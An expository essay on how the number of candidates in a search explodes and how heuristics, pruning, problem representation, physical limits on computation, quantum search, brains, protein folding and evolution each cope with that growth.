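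| Position after the move | Tiles out of place | Sum of distances | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| · 2 3 / 1 8 4 / 7 6 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 8 3 / 1 · 4 / 7 6 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 3 · / 1 8 4 / 7 6 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both estimates favour the right move. Pearl was struck by how easily people become convinced that the sum of distances can never exceed the true number of moves. They can't have checked every position, and they wanted an estimate because they don't know the true number.

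His explanation was that people solve an easier puzzle in their heads. The rules allow a tile to move to a square if that square is adjacent and empty. If the square didn't have to be empty, tiles could move over one another, and each could take the shortest path to its goal square regardless of the rest. The number of moves needed would then be the sum of the tiles' distances from their goal squares. Every solution of the real puzzle is also legal in this *relaxed* one, so the relaxed puzzle never needs more moves than the real one. If the square didn't have to be adjacent either, each misplaced tile could reach its goal square in one move, and the estimate would be the number of misplaced tiles. That estimate is quicker to compute but generally lower, and lower estimates make A* examine more positions.

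The same method works for the traveling salesman problem. Pearl imagines a salesman who pays for a trip only when he visits a city for the first time and travels free to any city he has already seen. The cost of the cheapest way to connect all the cities, which a program can find in about *n*² steps for *n* cities, is then a lower bound on the cost of a real tour. The proof that no shorter tour of the Korean bars exists also uses relaxation, but it allows a tour to include fractions of roads instead of free trips.

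Deleting a rule does not always make a problem easier. If tiles in the 8-puzzle could also jump diagonally over one another, solutions might be shorter, but there would be more moves to examine at every step and no obvious shortcut. Pearl therefore proposed a mechanical procedure that deletes rules until the problem splits into parts that hardly affect one another. When tiles can climb over one another, for example, the puzzle splits into eight separate problems, one for each tile.

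Relaxation also helps explain how one planner can handle many different goals. The driver can use straight-line distance for every errand in the region, and for each leg of an errand, because it depends on the terrain rather than the destination. It is useless for planning her finances, but there she can relax a different rule, for example by ignoring taxes at first.

### Almost perfect estimates

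The better the estimate, the less A* has to search, and with a perfect one it can go straight to the goal. But Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger proved in 2008 that in several standard planning problems, A* has to examine exponentially many positions even if its estimate is never wrong by more than a small constant. Ruml's tutorial *Suboptimal Heuristic Search* cites their paper under the heading "Optimal Search is Provably Impractical".

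A* cannot stop until it has examined every position it can reach whose total *g* + *h*, the cost so far plus the estimated cost remaining, is below the cost of the best solution. Suppose a hall has 20 lights to switch off, one at a time and in any order, and each switch costs 1. After *k* switches, 20 − *k* lights remain. If the estimate is one too low everywhere except at the goal, it is 19 − *k*, and the total for any unfinished position is *k* + (19 − *k*) = 19. A complete solution costs 20, so A* has to examine every unfinished position. There is one for each combination of lights that could still be on, which makes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 positions. With 30 lights there would be over a billion.

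A person would see that the order doesn't matter and go down the row. Ruml sees such repairs as corrections to a poor description of the problem. His own remedy is to accept solutions that may not be the best. A simple version from 1970 multiplies *h* by a fixed factor before adding it to *g*. With a factor of 1.5, the solution takes at most 1.5 times as many moves as the best one. In the hall of lights, positions nearer the goal now have lower totals, and the search examines only 24 positions if it prefers the goal whenever totals are tied. It also happens to find the best solution, although the guarantee allows up to 30 moves.

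Ruml treats Simon's aspiration level as a search problem too. A program receives a cost limit and must find any plan below it as quickly as possible. One method he describes ranks unfinished plans by the expected effort of completing them, divided by the probability that the finished plan will stay under the limit. This method solved 66 of 180 problems from a 2018 planning competition, while a search guided only by the lowest estimate of remaining cost solved 45.

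### Pruning the chess tree

A chess player, by contrast, already knows her legal moves and looks ahead to find out how good they are. From about 1958, chess programs avoided much of this work with a procedure called *alpha-beta pruning*.

Suppose White has examined every reply to one move and found that she will end up a pawn ahead whatever Black does. She turns to a second move, and the first reply she looks at costs her a knight. The second move is already worse than the first, so she can skip the remaining replies to it, even if one of them is stronger still. A search that prunes this way chooses the same move as a full search to the same depth.

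With 35 legal moves in each position, there are 35² = 1,225 positions after one move by each side. If White examines her best move first, she has to look at all 35 replies to it. If the first reply she examines to each of the other 34 moves refutes that move, she needs only those 34 replies, for a total of 69 positions. In general, with *b* legal moves in each position and a search *d* half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one player), alpha-beta must examine at least 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 final positions when *d* is even. At *d* = 8, the full tree has 35^8, or about 2.25 × 10^12, final positions, and alpha-beta needs at least 2 × 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. A computer that evaluates a million positions a second would take 26 days to search the full tree and three seconds to search alpha-beta's minimum.

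These figures assume that the program tries good moves first. If it always tries the worst first, alpha-beta saves nothing, so the order in which the generator produces moves determines how many positions the evaluator must score. Even the ideal order only halves the exponent. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) puts a game of about 80 half-moves at 10^123 lines of play, which perfect pruning would reduce to 10^61.

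### Brute force and the chess masters

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a review of AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar report that he saw the combinatorial explosion as the central reason for the field's failures. They agree that the obstacle was real, but they attribute the loss of funding in the 1970s to economics, hardware and the habits of research communities as well as mathematics.

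Newell and Simon took the explosion just as seriously, describing the task of intelligence as averting it. They admitted that few programs had reached expert level, among them Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, a program for chemists. Chess programs played like competent amateurs. They remarked that anyone could declare the field a success or a failure by setting the aspiration level low or high.

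They looked to strong human players for a better method. Some chess programs searched a million branches or more, but grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, which fits Simon's 1955 estimate from two positions. The grandmasters saved this effort mainly by considering very few moves at each point, usually the ones worth considering, rather than by looking less far ahead.

Newell and Simon attributed this to memory. A master recognises familiar arrangements of pieces, which bring suitable moves to mind. They estimated that master-level play requires around 50,000 such patterns. Some of the evidence came from experiments in which players saw a position for a few seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Masters did far better than beginners with positions from real games, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the experimenters had placed the pieces at random, so their memory was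 specific to chess. These experiments do not establish that mastery consists only of recognition, and later work with a simpler game found that practised players also plan further ahead.

Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to problem solving, but that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. In their view, a problem is hard because someone who knew too little would have to search a great deal to solve it. Someone who knows enough goes almost directly to the solution, and has to search again only when that knowledge is not enough.

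They therefore had little faith that a program could play good chess by brute force, relying on speed instead of a selective generator. They knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work, but programs that searched large trees had produced only modest results, and they considered the approach much less promising than it had seemed when research on computer chess began.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes. Without pruning, that would be enough to follow every line for just under seven half-moves, and ideal pruning would increase the depth to about thirteen.

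The match showed that Newell and Simon were wrong in their practical judgement that brute force was an unpromising route to good chess. Their pessimism rested on a sound calculation, since a machine a thousand times faster can search only two half-moves further without pruning, and four with the best possible pruning. But they underestimated how much a few extra half-moves improve play in chess. The benefit varies between games. The same approach did not produce a champion at Go, which has far more legal moves. AlphaZero later mastered both chess and Go by learning which moves to examine.

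Lighthill's point about exponential growth still held after Deep Blue. Thirty-six billion positions are a tiny fraction of 10^123 lines, and the machine never came near to playing out the whole game. Besides speed, it relied on alpha-beta pruning, a library of openings, and an evaluator that chess experts had helped to design.

The claim that the amount of search does not measure intelligence also held up, and the match is fairly good evidence for it. Kasparov can have examined only a tiny fraction of the positions that Deep Blue did, yet they finished one point apart.

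### Thirty-one tiles on a checkerboard

Sometimes a new description of the problem makes the search unnecessary. Newell and Simon's example starts with a checkerboard of 64 squares, which 32 tiles cover exactly if each tile covers two adjacent squares. The problem is whether 31 tiles can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off.

A person or program could try every arrangement and eventually find that none works, but it is quicker to count the colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so 31 tiles would cover 31 of each and cannot fit the cut board. The same short argument works for a board of a thousand squares by a thousand, where trying every arrangement would be hopeless.

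The colours are irrelevant to the question as stated. A tile fits on a plain white board in the same way, and a solver who represents the board as a list of empty squares has no colours to count. The difficulty lies in thinking of the colouring. Newell and Simon conceded that they might only have moved the search from possible coverings to possible representations, and they called the space of representations largely unexplored.

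The colouring doesn't answer every question of this kind either. If someone removes one black and one white square, the numbers of black and white squares still match, so the colouring doesn't settle whether the rest of the board can be covered. A different argument, which uses a closed path through every square of the board, shows that it always can.

### Constraints one can hold in the hand

Some methods fall between trying every arrangement and finding a proof like the one about colours. They use each constraint to discard many candidates at once. In *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025) measured how much search such constraints save in the Soma cube puzzle. Its seven differently shaped pieces fit together into a three-by-three-by-three cube in 240 ways, not counting rotations and reflections.

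One can also write the puzzle as a logical formula with more than 150,000 clauses, each stating a condition, such as that two pieces may not occupy the same cell. A person can solve the wooden puzzle but could not solve the formula by reasoning through it. Kardeş and colleagues suggest that the physical pieces change the search space. Solid pieces cannot overlap, for example, so someone holding them never has to consider the many assignments in which they do.

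To test this, they wrote a series of programs, each imitating some further feature of the physical puzzle. They compared them by *effective branching factor*, the value *b** for which a tree with *b** continuations at every step would contain as many positions as the program generated:

1 + *b** + (*b**)² + … + (*b**)^6 = *N*

The simplest program places pieces at random, never putting two in the same space, and backs up when it gets stuck. Its effective branching factor is 9.52. Filling the cells in a fixed order from one corner, so that the pieces touch as they would in the hand, lowers the branching factor to 6.89. This reduces the whole tree from about 830,000 positions to 125,000. A variant fills the bottom layer first, as people tend to do on a table because of gravity.

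Two further techniques reduced the search the most. The first checks for holes that no piece can fill. Every piece consists of at least three small cubes, so if a partial assembly encloses an empty space of one or two cells, the program discards every way of completing that assembly. The second technique, which gave the greatest reduction of all, prepares a list of dead ends and a store of *landmarks*, partial assemblies that lead to many solutions. The program can then jump to a landmark and search from there.

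Another of their programs starts with the empty cell that the fewest remaining pieces can fill. People do something similar when they arrange a meeting of five colleagues. They start with the person whose diary is fullest, because if she has only two free afternoons, they can rule out most combinations of time and room without considering each one.

On Newell and Simon's definition, a solver searches whenever she modifies partial solutions until one passes the test. The organiser's planning therefore counts as search, even though it doesn't involve listing complete plans and rejecting them. A* doesn't list complete routes either, and Newell and Simon had already counted the equation as a search although it involved no trial and error. Thinking of search only as producing finished candidates and discarding most of them makes the explosion look more hopeless than it is.

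Kardeş and colleagues ran programs and did not observe people solving the cube. They based the link to human thinking on earlier psychological research, comparing landmarks with the familiar patterns that experts store. Their measurements therefore show how much each constraint can reduce the search for a solver who uses it, but not how much people use these constraints.

They also reported that the more landmarks a program stored, the fewer steps it took to solve the puzzle, but the longer it had to search beforehand to find them. Similarly, a chess master needs years of study and play to learn her patterns, and a count of the lines she examines at the board doesn't include that time.

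## The physical ceiling on computation, from 1961

By the time Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, physicists had spent more than thirty years working out how fast computers could get. Some of the limits they found concern the heat a computer must give off, and others concern how many steps it can take per second with a given amount of energy.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that computing necessarily produces heat only when an operation loses information. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the result can work out the original bit. Erasing sets the bit to 0 whatever it was, so nobody can recover the earlier value from the result.

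The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so the information removed from a bit has to go somewhere. Seth Lloyd explained in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a machine has only moved the value if it transfers it to another bit, but has erased it and given off heat if the value disappears into the random motion of molecules. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) gives the general rule that an operation taking *n* equally likely states to *m* equally likely ones releases at least *kT* ln(*n*/*m*) of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing a bit takes two states to one, so it releases at least *kT* ln 2, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Experimenters have since tested the principle, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) lists several of their papers,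 including one on a single atom.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can carry out any computation using only steps that lose no information. In an exhaustive search, for example, the machine keeps the current candidate's number in a counter and tests that candidate. If the candidate passes, the machine copies its number into a blank register. Either way, it then runs the test backwards to restore its working memory without erasing anything, and adds 1 to the counter. Each of these steps can be reversed, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat from the search.

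Bennett's original method for reversible computing stored a record of every step, which for some compact programs means exponentially more memory. Later versions need less, and *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* describes the extra time and memory as modest if the machine may keep a copy of its input. Real machines also make errors, and Lloyd points out that correcting those errors requires erasing bits. Landauer's figure is therefore a firm limit for machines that erase bits as they compute, including almost every computer in use, but not for search in general.

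### Steps per second

In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit on the speed of computation. By Einstein's formula, a mass of *m* kilograms contains *mc*² joules of energy. Dividing by Planck's constant *h* converts this energy into a frequency, *mc*²/*h*, which gives a limit of about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the quantum relation between energy and time.

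In 1998, Margolus and Levitin's *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* gave a similar limit a more rigorous basis. A physical system whose average energy is *E* above its lowest possible level takes at least *h*/(4*E*) to change into a state that a measurement can distinguish from the original with certainty.

1. A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. Let *S*(*t*) be the overlap between the starting state and the state after time *t*. It begins at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are fully distinguishable.
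2. *S* is a complex number. Applying the inequality cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*), which holds for all *x* ≥ 0, to each part gives Re *S* ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* + (2/π) Im *S*.
3. When the overlap is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, so *t* is at least *h*/4*E*.

A system can switch back and forth between two states at this rate, but it can pass through a long series of new states only half as fast. One extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 new states a second. Noisy systems do worse. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system can never reach the limit if it has some chance of being in every one of its possible states.

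Lloyd applied the faster rate to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter occupying one litre, with all its energy available for computing. It could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine. With its memory in full use, it would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting its errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

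These figures assume that each operation takes the computer to a distinguishable new state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that does not need to do this. It occupies many stages of a calculation at once, so its overall state hardly changes from one step to the next. It passes through only about three distinguishable states however long the calculation is, and the number of steps per second for a given energy has no upper limit. Jordan concluded that a ceiling on speed requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. The design he works through in detail needs at least one quantum bit per step, so it is of little use for a search that would need more quantum bits than the available matter can hold.

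### How many choices could anyone enumerate?

Suppose the delivery driver has *n* customers and must decide which of them to visit today. Each customer is a yes-or-no choice, so there are 2^*n* possible combinations. If we generously assume that a computer can generate and score a combination in a single operation, it can check every combination as long as 2^*n* is no larger than its total number of operations. The largest possible *n* is then the base-2 logarithm of that total.

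The largest imaginable computer would use everything in the observable universe. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated its total capacity in three steps.

1. If the universe has existed for a time *t*, light can have reached us from a volume of roughly *c*³*t*³.
2. With matter at a density *ρ*, that volume contains energy of about *ρc*² × *c*³*t*³ = *ρc*⁵*t*³.
3. Dividing by *ħ*, which is *h*/2π, gives the operations per second, and multiplying by *t* gives a total of about *ρc*⁵*t*⁴/*ħ*.

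The total is about 10^120 operations for a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about ten billion years. The table compares this with smaller budgets. The last column gives the number of cities for which each budget could list every round trip, at one operation per trip.

| Search budget | Operations | Yes-or-no choices | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion operations a second for a year | 3 × 10^16 | 55 | 19 |
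| A large training run for a language model | 5 × 10^26 | 89 | 27 |
| All computers up to 2001, on Lloyd's high estimate | 2 × 10^31 | 104 | 30 |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter for a year | 3 × 10^47 | 158 | 40 |
| The ultimate laptop for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 | 47 |
| A computer with the Earth's mass, running for the age of the Earth | 1.2 × 10^92 | 306 | 66 |
| The observable universe so far | 10^120 | 399 | 81 |

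Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the number of operations allows only one more choice, and the exact constants matter very little. The Earth-mass computer can check every combination of 306 choices at Bremermann's rate and 308 at Lloyd's. Bremermann's rounder total of 10^93 operations gives 309. He called any problem that needs more operations than this "transcomputational". Such problems can look ordinary. An 18-by-18 grid of black or white cells, for example, has 2^324 possible patterns.

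Waiting longer would not help much either. *Universal Limits on Computation* estimates how much computing remains possible if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating and carries matter out of reach. The amount is finite and comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past. If the two were equal, using the whole future as well would double the total, which would let a search cover one more two-way choice.

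Few developers publish the size of their largest training runs, so 5 × 10^26 may be too low for the newest models, but a run a hundred times larger would add fewer than seven binary choices. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, the run in the table could list all 10^25 sequences of five fragments, but not all 10^30 sequences of six. Training instead teaches language models which continuations are likely.

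Cipher designers rely on the same arithmetic. A good cipher, like the lock whose dials don't click, gives no sign that a guess is nearly right. At one operation per key, an Earth-mass computer running at Bremermann's limit could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but it would need more than 10^71 years to try every 512-bit key.

### What a quantum computer would add

A quantum computer can hold a combination of all the candidates at once, but it can't examine them all in one step, because measuring the combination yields only one candidate at random. In *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, Lov Grover (1996) found a way to make the right one more likely to appear.

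With four candidates, one of them correct, each begins with an *amplitude* of 0.5, a number whose square is the probability of finding that candidate. The computer tests all four together and reverses the sign of the correct one, giving 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then reflects each amplitude about this average. The three wrong candidates move from 0.25 above the average to 0.25 below it, which is 0. The correct one moves from 0.75 below the average to 0.75 above it, which is 1. A measurement is then certain to find the correct candidate after a single test, whereas an ordinary search could need three.

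With more candidates, the computer repeats the two operations, and each round at first raises the correct candidate's amplitude by about 2/√*N*. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to √*N*. The silent lock with a million combinations takes about 785 rounds, compared with an average of 500,000 attempts for a thief.

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that any quantum method needs at least on the order of √*N* tests to find the one passing candidate among *N* when testing is the only way to learn about a candidate. They compared the case where every candidate fails with the case where a single unknown candidate passes. To succeed, the computer must end up in noticeably different states in the two cases. Because any candidate could be the one that passes, the computer has to spread its amplitude over all *N*, so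 each test can separate the two states by only about 2/√*N*. After *k* tests the distance is at most about 2*k*/√*N*, so making it large takes on the order of √*N* tests.

A quantum search of *R* operations can therefore cover about *R*² candidates instead of *R*, which at most doubles the number of yes-or-no choices. The training run would go from 89 choices to 177, and the universe from 399 to about 797. These figures assume one long search with no overhead. Splitting the candidates among a hundred quantum computers makes the search only ten times faster, because the operations each one needs fall only with the square root of its share. The universe's operations would have to run in parallel across enormous distances, so its gain would be far smaller.

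Bennett and colleagues stressed that their proof does not rule out faster quantum methods for problems with exploitable structure. Peter Shor had already found one for factoring numbers in 1994, and it gives much more than a square-root speedup.

### The budget of a brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that at Landauer's limit this would allow 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Over 80 years that comes to 1.7 × 10^31, or about 2^104, almost the same as Lloyd's estimate for all the computers built up to 2001.

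Real neurons use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, Laughlin and colleagues measured energy use of around 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit in the visual system of blowflies, about 17 million times that minimum. At that rate, 20 watts would be enough to process about 10^24 bits in a lifetime. Energy use per bit varies between types of neuron and between tasks, so this is only a rough guide to the human brain.

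Another way to set the budget is to count spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives typical rates in the cortex of a few spikes a second and about two bits per spike. If all 86 billion neurons fired three times a second, they would produce about 6.5 × 10^20 spikes in 80 years. Dividing the energy a 20-watt brain uses in that time by the number of spikes gives about 8 × 10^-11 joules per spike, including the energy for everything else the brain does to stay alive.

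By contrast, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's power for computing and communication at about 3 watts and the Landauer limit for the same work at 2.37 watts, which would leave the brain almost no room to become more efficient. The calculation treats every new stretch of a neuron's voltage curve as erasing the previous one. At body temperature, 2.37 watts would correspond to about nine billion erased bits per neuron per second. That is hard to reconcile with a few spikes of two bits each, so the high efficiency seems to result mainly from what the calculation counts as information.

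The lowest limit comes from human behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, although their senses take in about a billion. Ten bits is enough to pick one item out of 1,024 equally likely ones. A fast typist works at about this rate, hitting about ten keys a second, because each letter of English text carries only about one bit when readers can largely predict it from the letters before. If judging an option takes one bit, someone who did nothing else for 80 years, without sleeping, could judge about 25 billion options.

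| Budget for 80 years | Total | Yes-or-no choices |
|---|---|---|
| Erasures at Landauer's limit | 1.7 × 10^31 | 104 |
| Bits at the blowfly's energy cost | 10^24 | 80 |
| Spikes | 6.5 × 10^20 | 69 |
| Verdicts at 10 bits a second | 2.5 × 10^10 | 35 |

The behavioural figure is the easiest to dispute. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as pressing a different key, but not pressing the same key harder. For the same reason, it leaves out options that a person considers and rejects. A chess player who thinks for three minutes and then picks one of 35 legal moves has produced about five bits, whether she examined two lines or fifty. The measure also depends on which alternatives the researcher assumes were possible. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Claude Shannon, who founded information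 theory, warned against applying it too freely in other fields.

The figure of 10 bits a second measures output, and the number of options a person can examine in private may be higher. That number would have to be a thousand times higher to add ten choices to the last row.

There is also evidence that people often don't check options one by one. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which Hick varied the number of possible responses in a simple task. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling added the same delay. Checking the responses in turn would have taken about twice as long with each doubling.

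### Methods that don't enumerate

Bremermann concluded in 1962 that sheer quantity of data processing would never solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, and that researchers would have to look for refinements and tricks. His limit applies to the number of operations a computer can perform, so it rules out searching 2^400 candidates only for methods that must check each one individually.

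All the operations in the history of the universe would be enough to list the round trips through at most 81 cities. Yet Cook's team proved that its tour of 81,998 Korean bars was the shortest by ruling out large groups of tours at once. Whether another problem allows such shortcuts depends on its mathematical structure, not on physics.

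## How proteins, evolution and cells search, from 1969

A protein starts out as a limp chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which cells use 20 kinds. The chain then folds into the shape it needs to do its work. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain has far too many possible shapes to try one by one.

### A chain with 5 × 10^47 shapes

*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives the usual version of the puzzle. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds between neighbours. If each bond can take three positions, the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10^27 years, yet many proteins fold in seconds or less.

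Levinthal's own numbers, in *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), were different. He counted 10^300 configurations for 150 amino acids and estimated that a chain could try at most about 10^8 of them before it settled. He thought that neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable contacts, which then guide the rest of the folding. He also doubted that the final shape must have the lowest energy. It only had to be stable enough to survive in the cell, much as a satisficer takes the first acceptable option. As evidence he described a mutant enzyme that formed only below 37°C but, once formed, stayed intact up to 90°C. The slow step turned out to be the joining of the enzyme's two halves, so the experiment is better evidence of how proteins assemble than of how a single chain folds.

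Zwanzig and his co-authors calculated how much guidance a chain needs. In their model, each bond is either correct or incorrect and changes independently of the others. They derived the folding time from equations for the number of incorrect bonds, but a shorter argument leads to the same formula.

1. A correct bond goes wrong at a rate *k*₀, and an incorrect one becomes correct at a rate *k*₁. If there are *v* wrong positions for each right one, and a wrong position costs an extra energy *U*, the ratio *r* = *k*₀/*k*₁ equals *v*e^(−*U*/*kT*). Here *kT* is the typical energy of random thermal motion.
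2. In the long run, each bond is correct for a fraction 1/(1 + *r*) of the time. All *N* bonds are correct together for a fraction 1/(1 + *r*)^*N*.
3. Each visit to the fully correct shape lasts about 1/(*Nk*₀), until one of the *N* bonds goes wrong. For such short visits to add up to that fraction, the average wait between them must be about (1 + *r*)^*N*/(*Nk*₀).

The table applies the formula to 100 bonds with two wrong positions each, when an incorrect bond corrects itself a billion times a second.

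| Energy cost of a wrong bond | Average time to reach the correct shape |
|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10^28 years |
| 1 *kT* | 380,000 years |
| 2 *kT* | 1 second |
| 3 *kT* | About a millionth of a second |

An energy penalty of 2 *kT* raises the share of time that a bond is correct from 33% to 79%, and the formula multiplies this modest gain across a hundred bonds. Each bond can settle independently, like a lock dial that clicks at the right number. Zwanzig's team borrows a similar example from Richard Dawkins. A monkey typing at random would need about 10^40 keystrokes to produce a particular 28-character line of *Hamlet*, but about 3,000 if it could not change letters that were already right.

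Zwanzig and colleagues acknowledge that their model is too simple to describe a real protein. It assumes that the correct position of each bond is also the one with the lowest local energy. At 2 *kT*, the finished chain would also keep all its bonds correct for only about 40 trillionths of a second, so a working protein needs other forces to hold it together. Still, the model shows that a small local bias is enough to remove the paradox. *The Levinthal paradox* (Karplus, 1997) reports that researchers had by then largely replaced the picture of a random search with one in which a bias over much of the energy surface leads the protein to its folded state by many routes.

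Folding times can still grow very fast with length. *Life in Phases* estimates them from the energy needed to maintain a boundary between the folded and unfolded parts of a chain. For a chain of *L* amino acids, the area of this boundary grows roughly as *L*^(2/3), the way a ball's surface grows with its volume. The estimates run from 10 nanoseconds × e^(0.5*L*^(2/3)) for simple folds to 10 nanoseconds × e^(1.5*L*^(2/3)) for complicated ones. That gives a range of half a millisecond to twelve days for 100 amino acids, and a quarter of a second to six million years for 200.

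A protein that took six million years to fold would be useless to a cell. Levinthal suspected that a random chain of 150 amino acids would probably not have a unique shape. The proteins in living things fold quickly partly because evolution has kept the sequences that do, which raises the question of how evolution found those sequences.

### From WORD to GENE

A chain of 100 amino acids can have 20^100 different sequences, or about 10^130. That is about ten billion times Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe could have performed so far. In 1969 the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury argued that only a minute share of these sequences could ever have existed on Earth. If each gene were as unique as it seemed, mutations would almost never produce a useful protein, and natural selection would have nothing to act on.

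The biologist John Maynard Smith replied that mutation starts from proteins that already work. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970), he compared evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every word on the way must be a real one. WORD becomes GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. Intermediate proteins likewise have to work. If a protein needs two changes to improve and either change alone ruins it, selection usually removes the carriers of the first before the second can occur.

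He then asked how common working proteins must be for such walks to continue. Let *N* be the number of proteins that one mutation can produce from a given protein, and *f* the fraction of them that are at least as good in some environment. If *fN* is greater than 1, working proteins form a connected network. In a chain of 100 amino acids, each could change into 19 others, which gives 1,900 neighbouring proteins. Under the genetic code, single mutations can reach only about 1,000 of these, so *f* must be more than roughly 1 in 1,000.

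This requirement applies only to the neighbours of working proteins. The fraction of all sequences that work can be far lower, just as changing one letter of a real word produces another word more often than typing random letters does. Maynard Smith pointed to growing evidence that many single substitutions make little difference to how a protein works.

Some useful proteins may still be out of reach. Maynard Smith (1962), in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, compared them to ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE, which players can turn into one another but into hardly anything else. An editor's note to that essay gives an equation for the share *p* of useful proteins that evolution cannot reach:

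*p* = e^(*fN*(*p* − 1))

The share is 69% when *fN* is 1.2, 20% when it is 2 and 0.7% when it is 5. The equation treats the links between proteins as random, so these figures only indicate how strongly the share depends on *fN*.

### Six trillion random proteins

Maynard Smith stressed that the word game does not explain where the first working proteins came from, because they had no working predecessors. Whether they could have arisen by chance depends on how often a random sequence does anything useful. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) searched 6 × 10^12 proteins, each containing 80 random amino acids, for any that would bind to ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for much of a cell's work. They attached every protein to the RNA molecule that encodes it, so that they could recover the sequences of those that bound. They found four new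 ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to one another or to any known biological protein.

Four in 6 × 10^12 is one in 1.5 trillion. In ASBMB's *Close to a miracle*, Szostak puts the frequency at about one in 10^11, which would be consistent with the lower figure if the procedure lost some working proteins. At his rate, a random protein is about as likely to bind ATP as it is to have particular amino acids in eight or nine fixed places, with the other seventy or so free to vary. About 10^93 of the 10^104 possible sequences of that length would then bind ATP.

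The fraction of random proteins that work depends on the function. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* cites an experiment in which one in 10^8 random chains of 50 amino acids blocked the uptake of an antibiotic. It also argues that enzymes which need particular amino acids in a precise arrangement must be much rarer, since no random library has produced one. But finding none in a library of 10^12 proteins shows only that such enzymes are rarer than about one in 10^12, not how many mutations separate them from a simpler protein that already works.

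### Has life already tried everything?

Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, reject the usual assumption that evolution has sampled almost none of the possible protein sequences. Their upper limit of 4 × 10^43 sequences assumes 10^30 bacteria with 10^4 genes each, and that every gene turns into a completely new one every year for four billion years. Their lower limit of 4 × 10^21 assumes 10^9 species with 1,000 sequences each. They say that one sequence per species changes each year, but that would give only 4 × 10^18, and the published figure requires all 1,000 to change each year.

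They also argue that the search space is much smaller than 10^130. Many proteins contain working parts of only about 50 amino acids, and the exact identity of most amino acids seems not to matter. In one theoretical model, amino acids differ only in whether they attract or repel water, and one version of it includes only 33 positions on the protein's surface. The table shows how much of each space the upper limit would cover if no trial were repeated.

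| Positions that matter | Kinds of amino acid | Possible sequences | Share covered by 4 × 10^43 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1.3 × 10^130 | 1 in 3 × 10^86 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^65 | 1 in 3 × 10^21 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 × 10^47 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 33 | 20 | 9 × 10^42 | All |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 × 10^30 | All |

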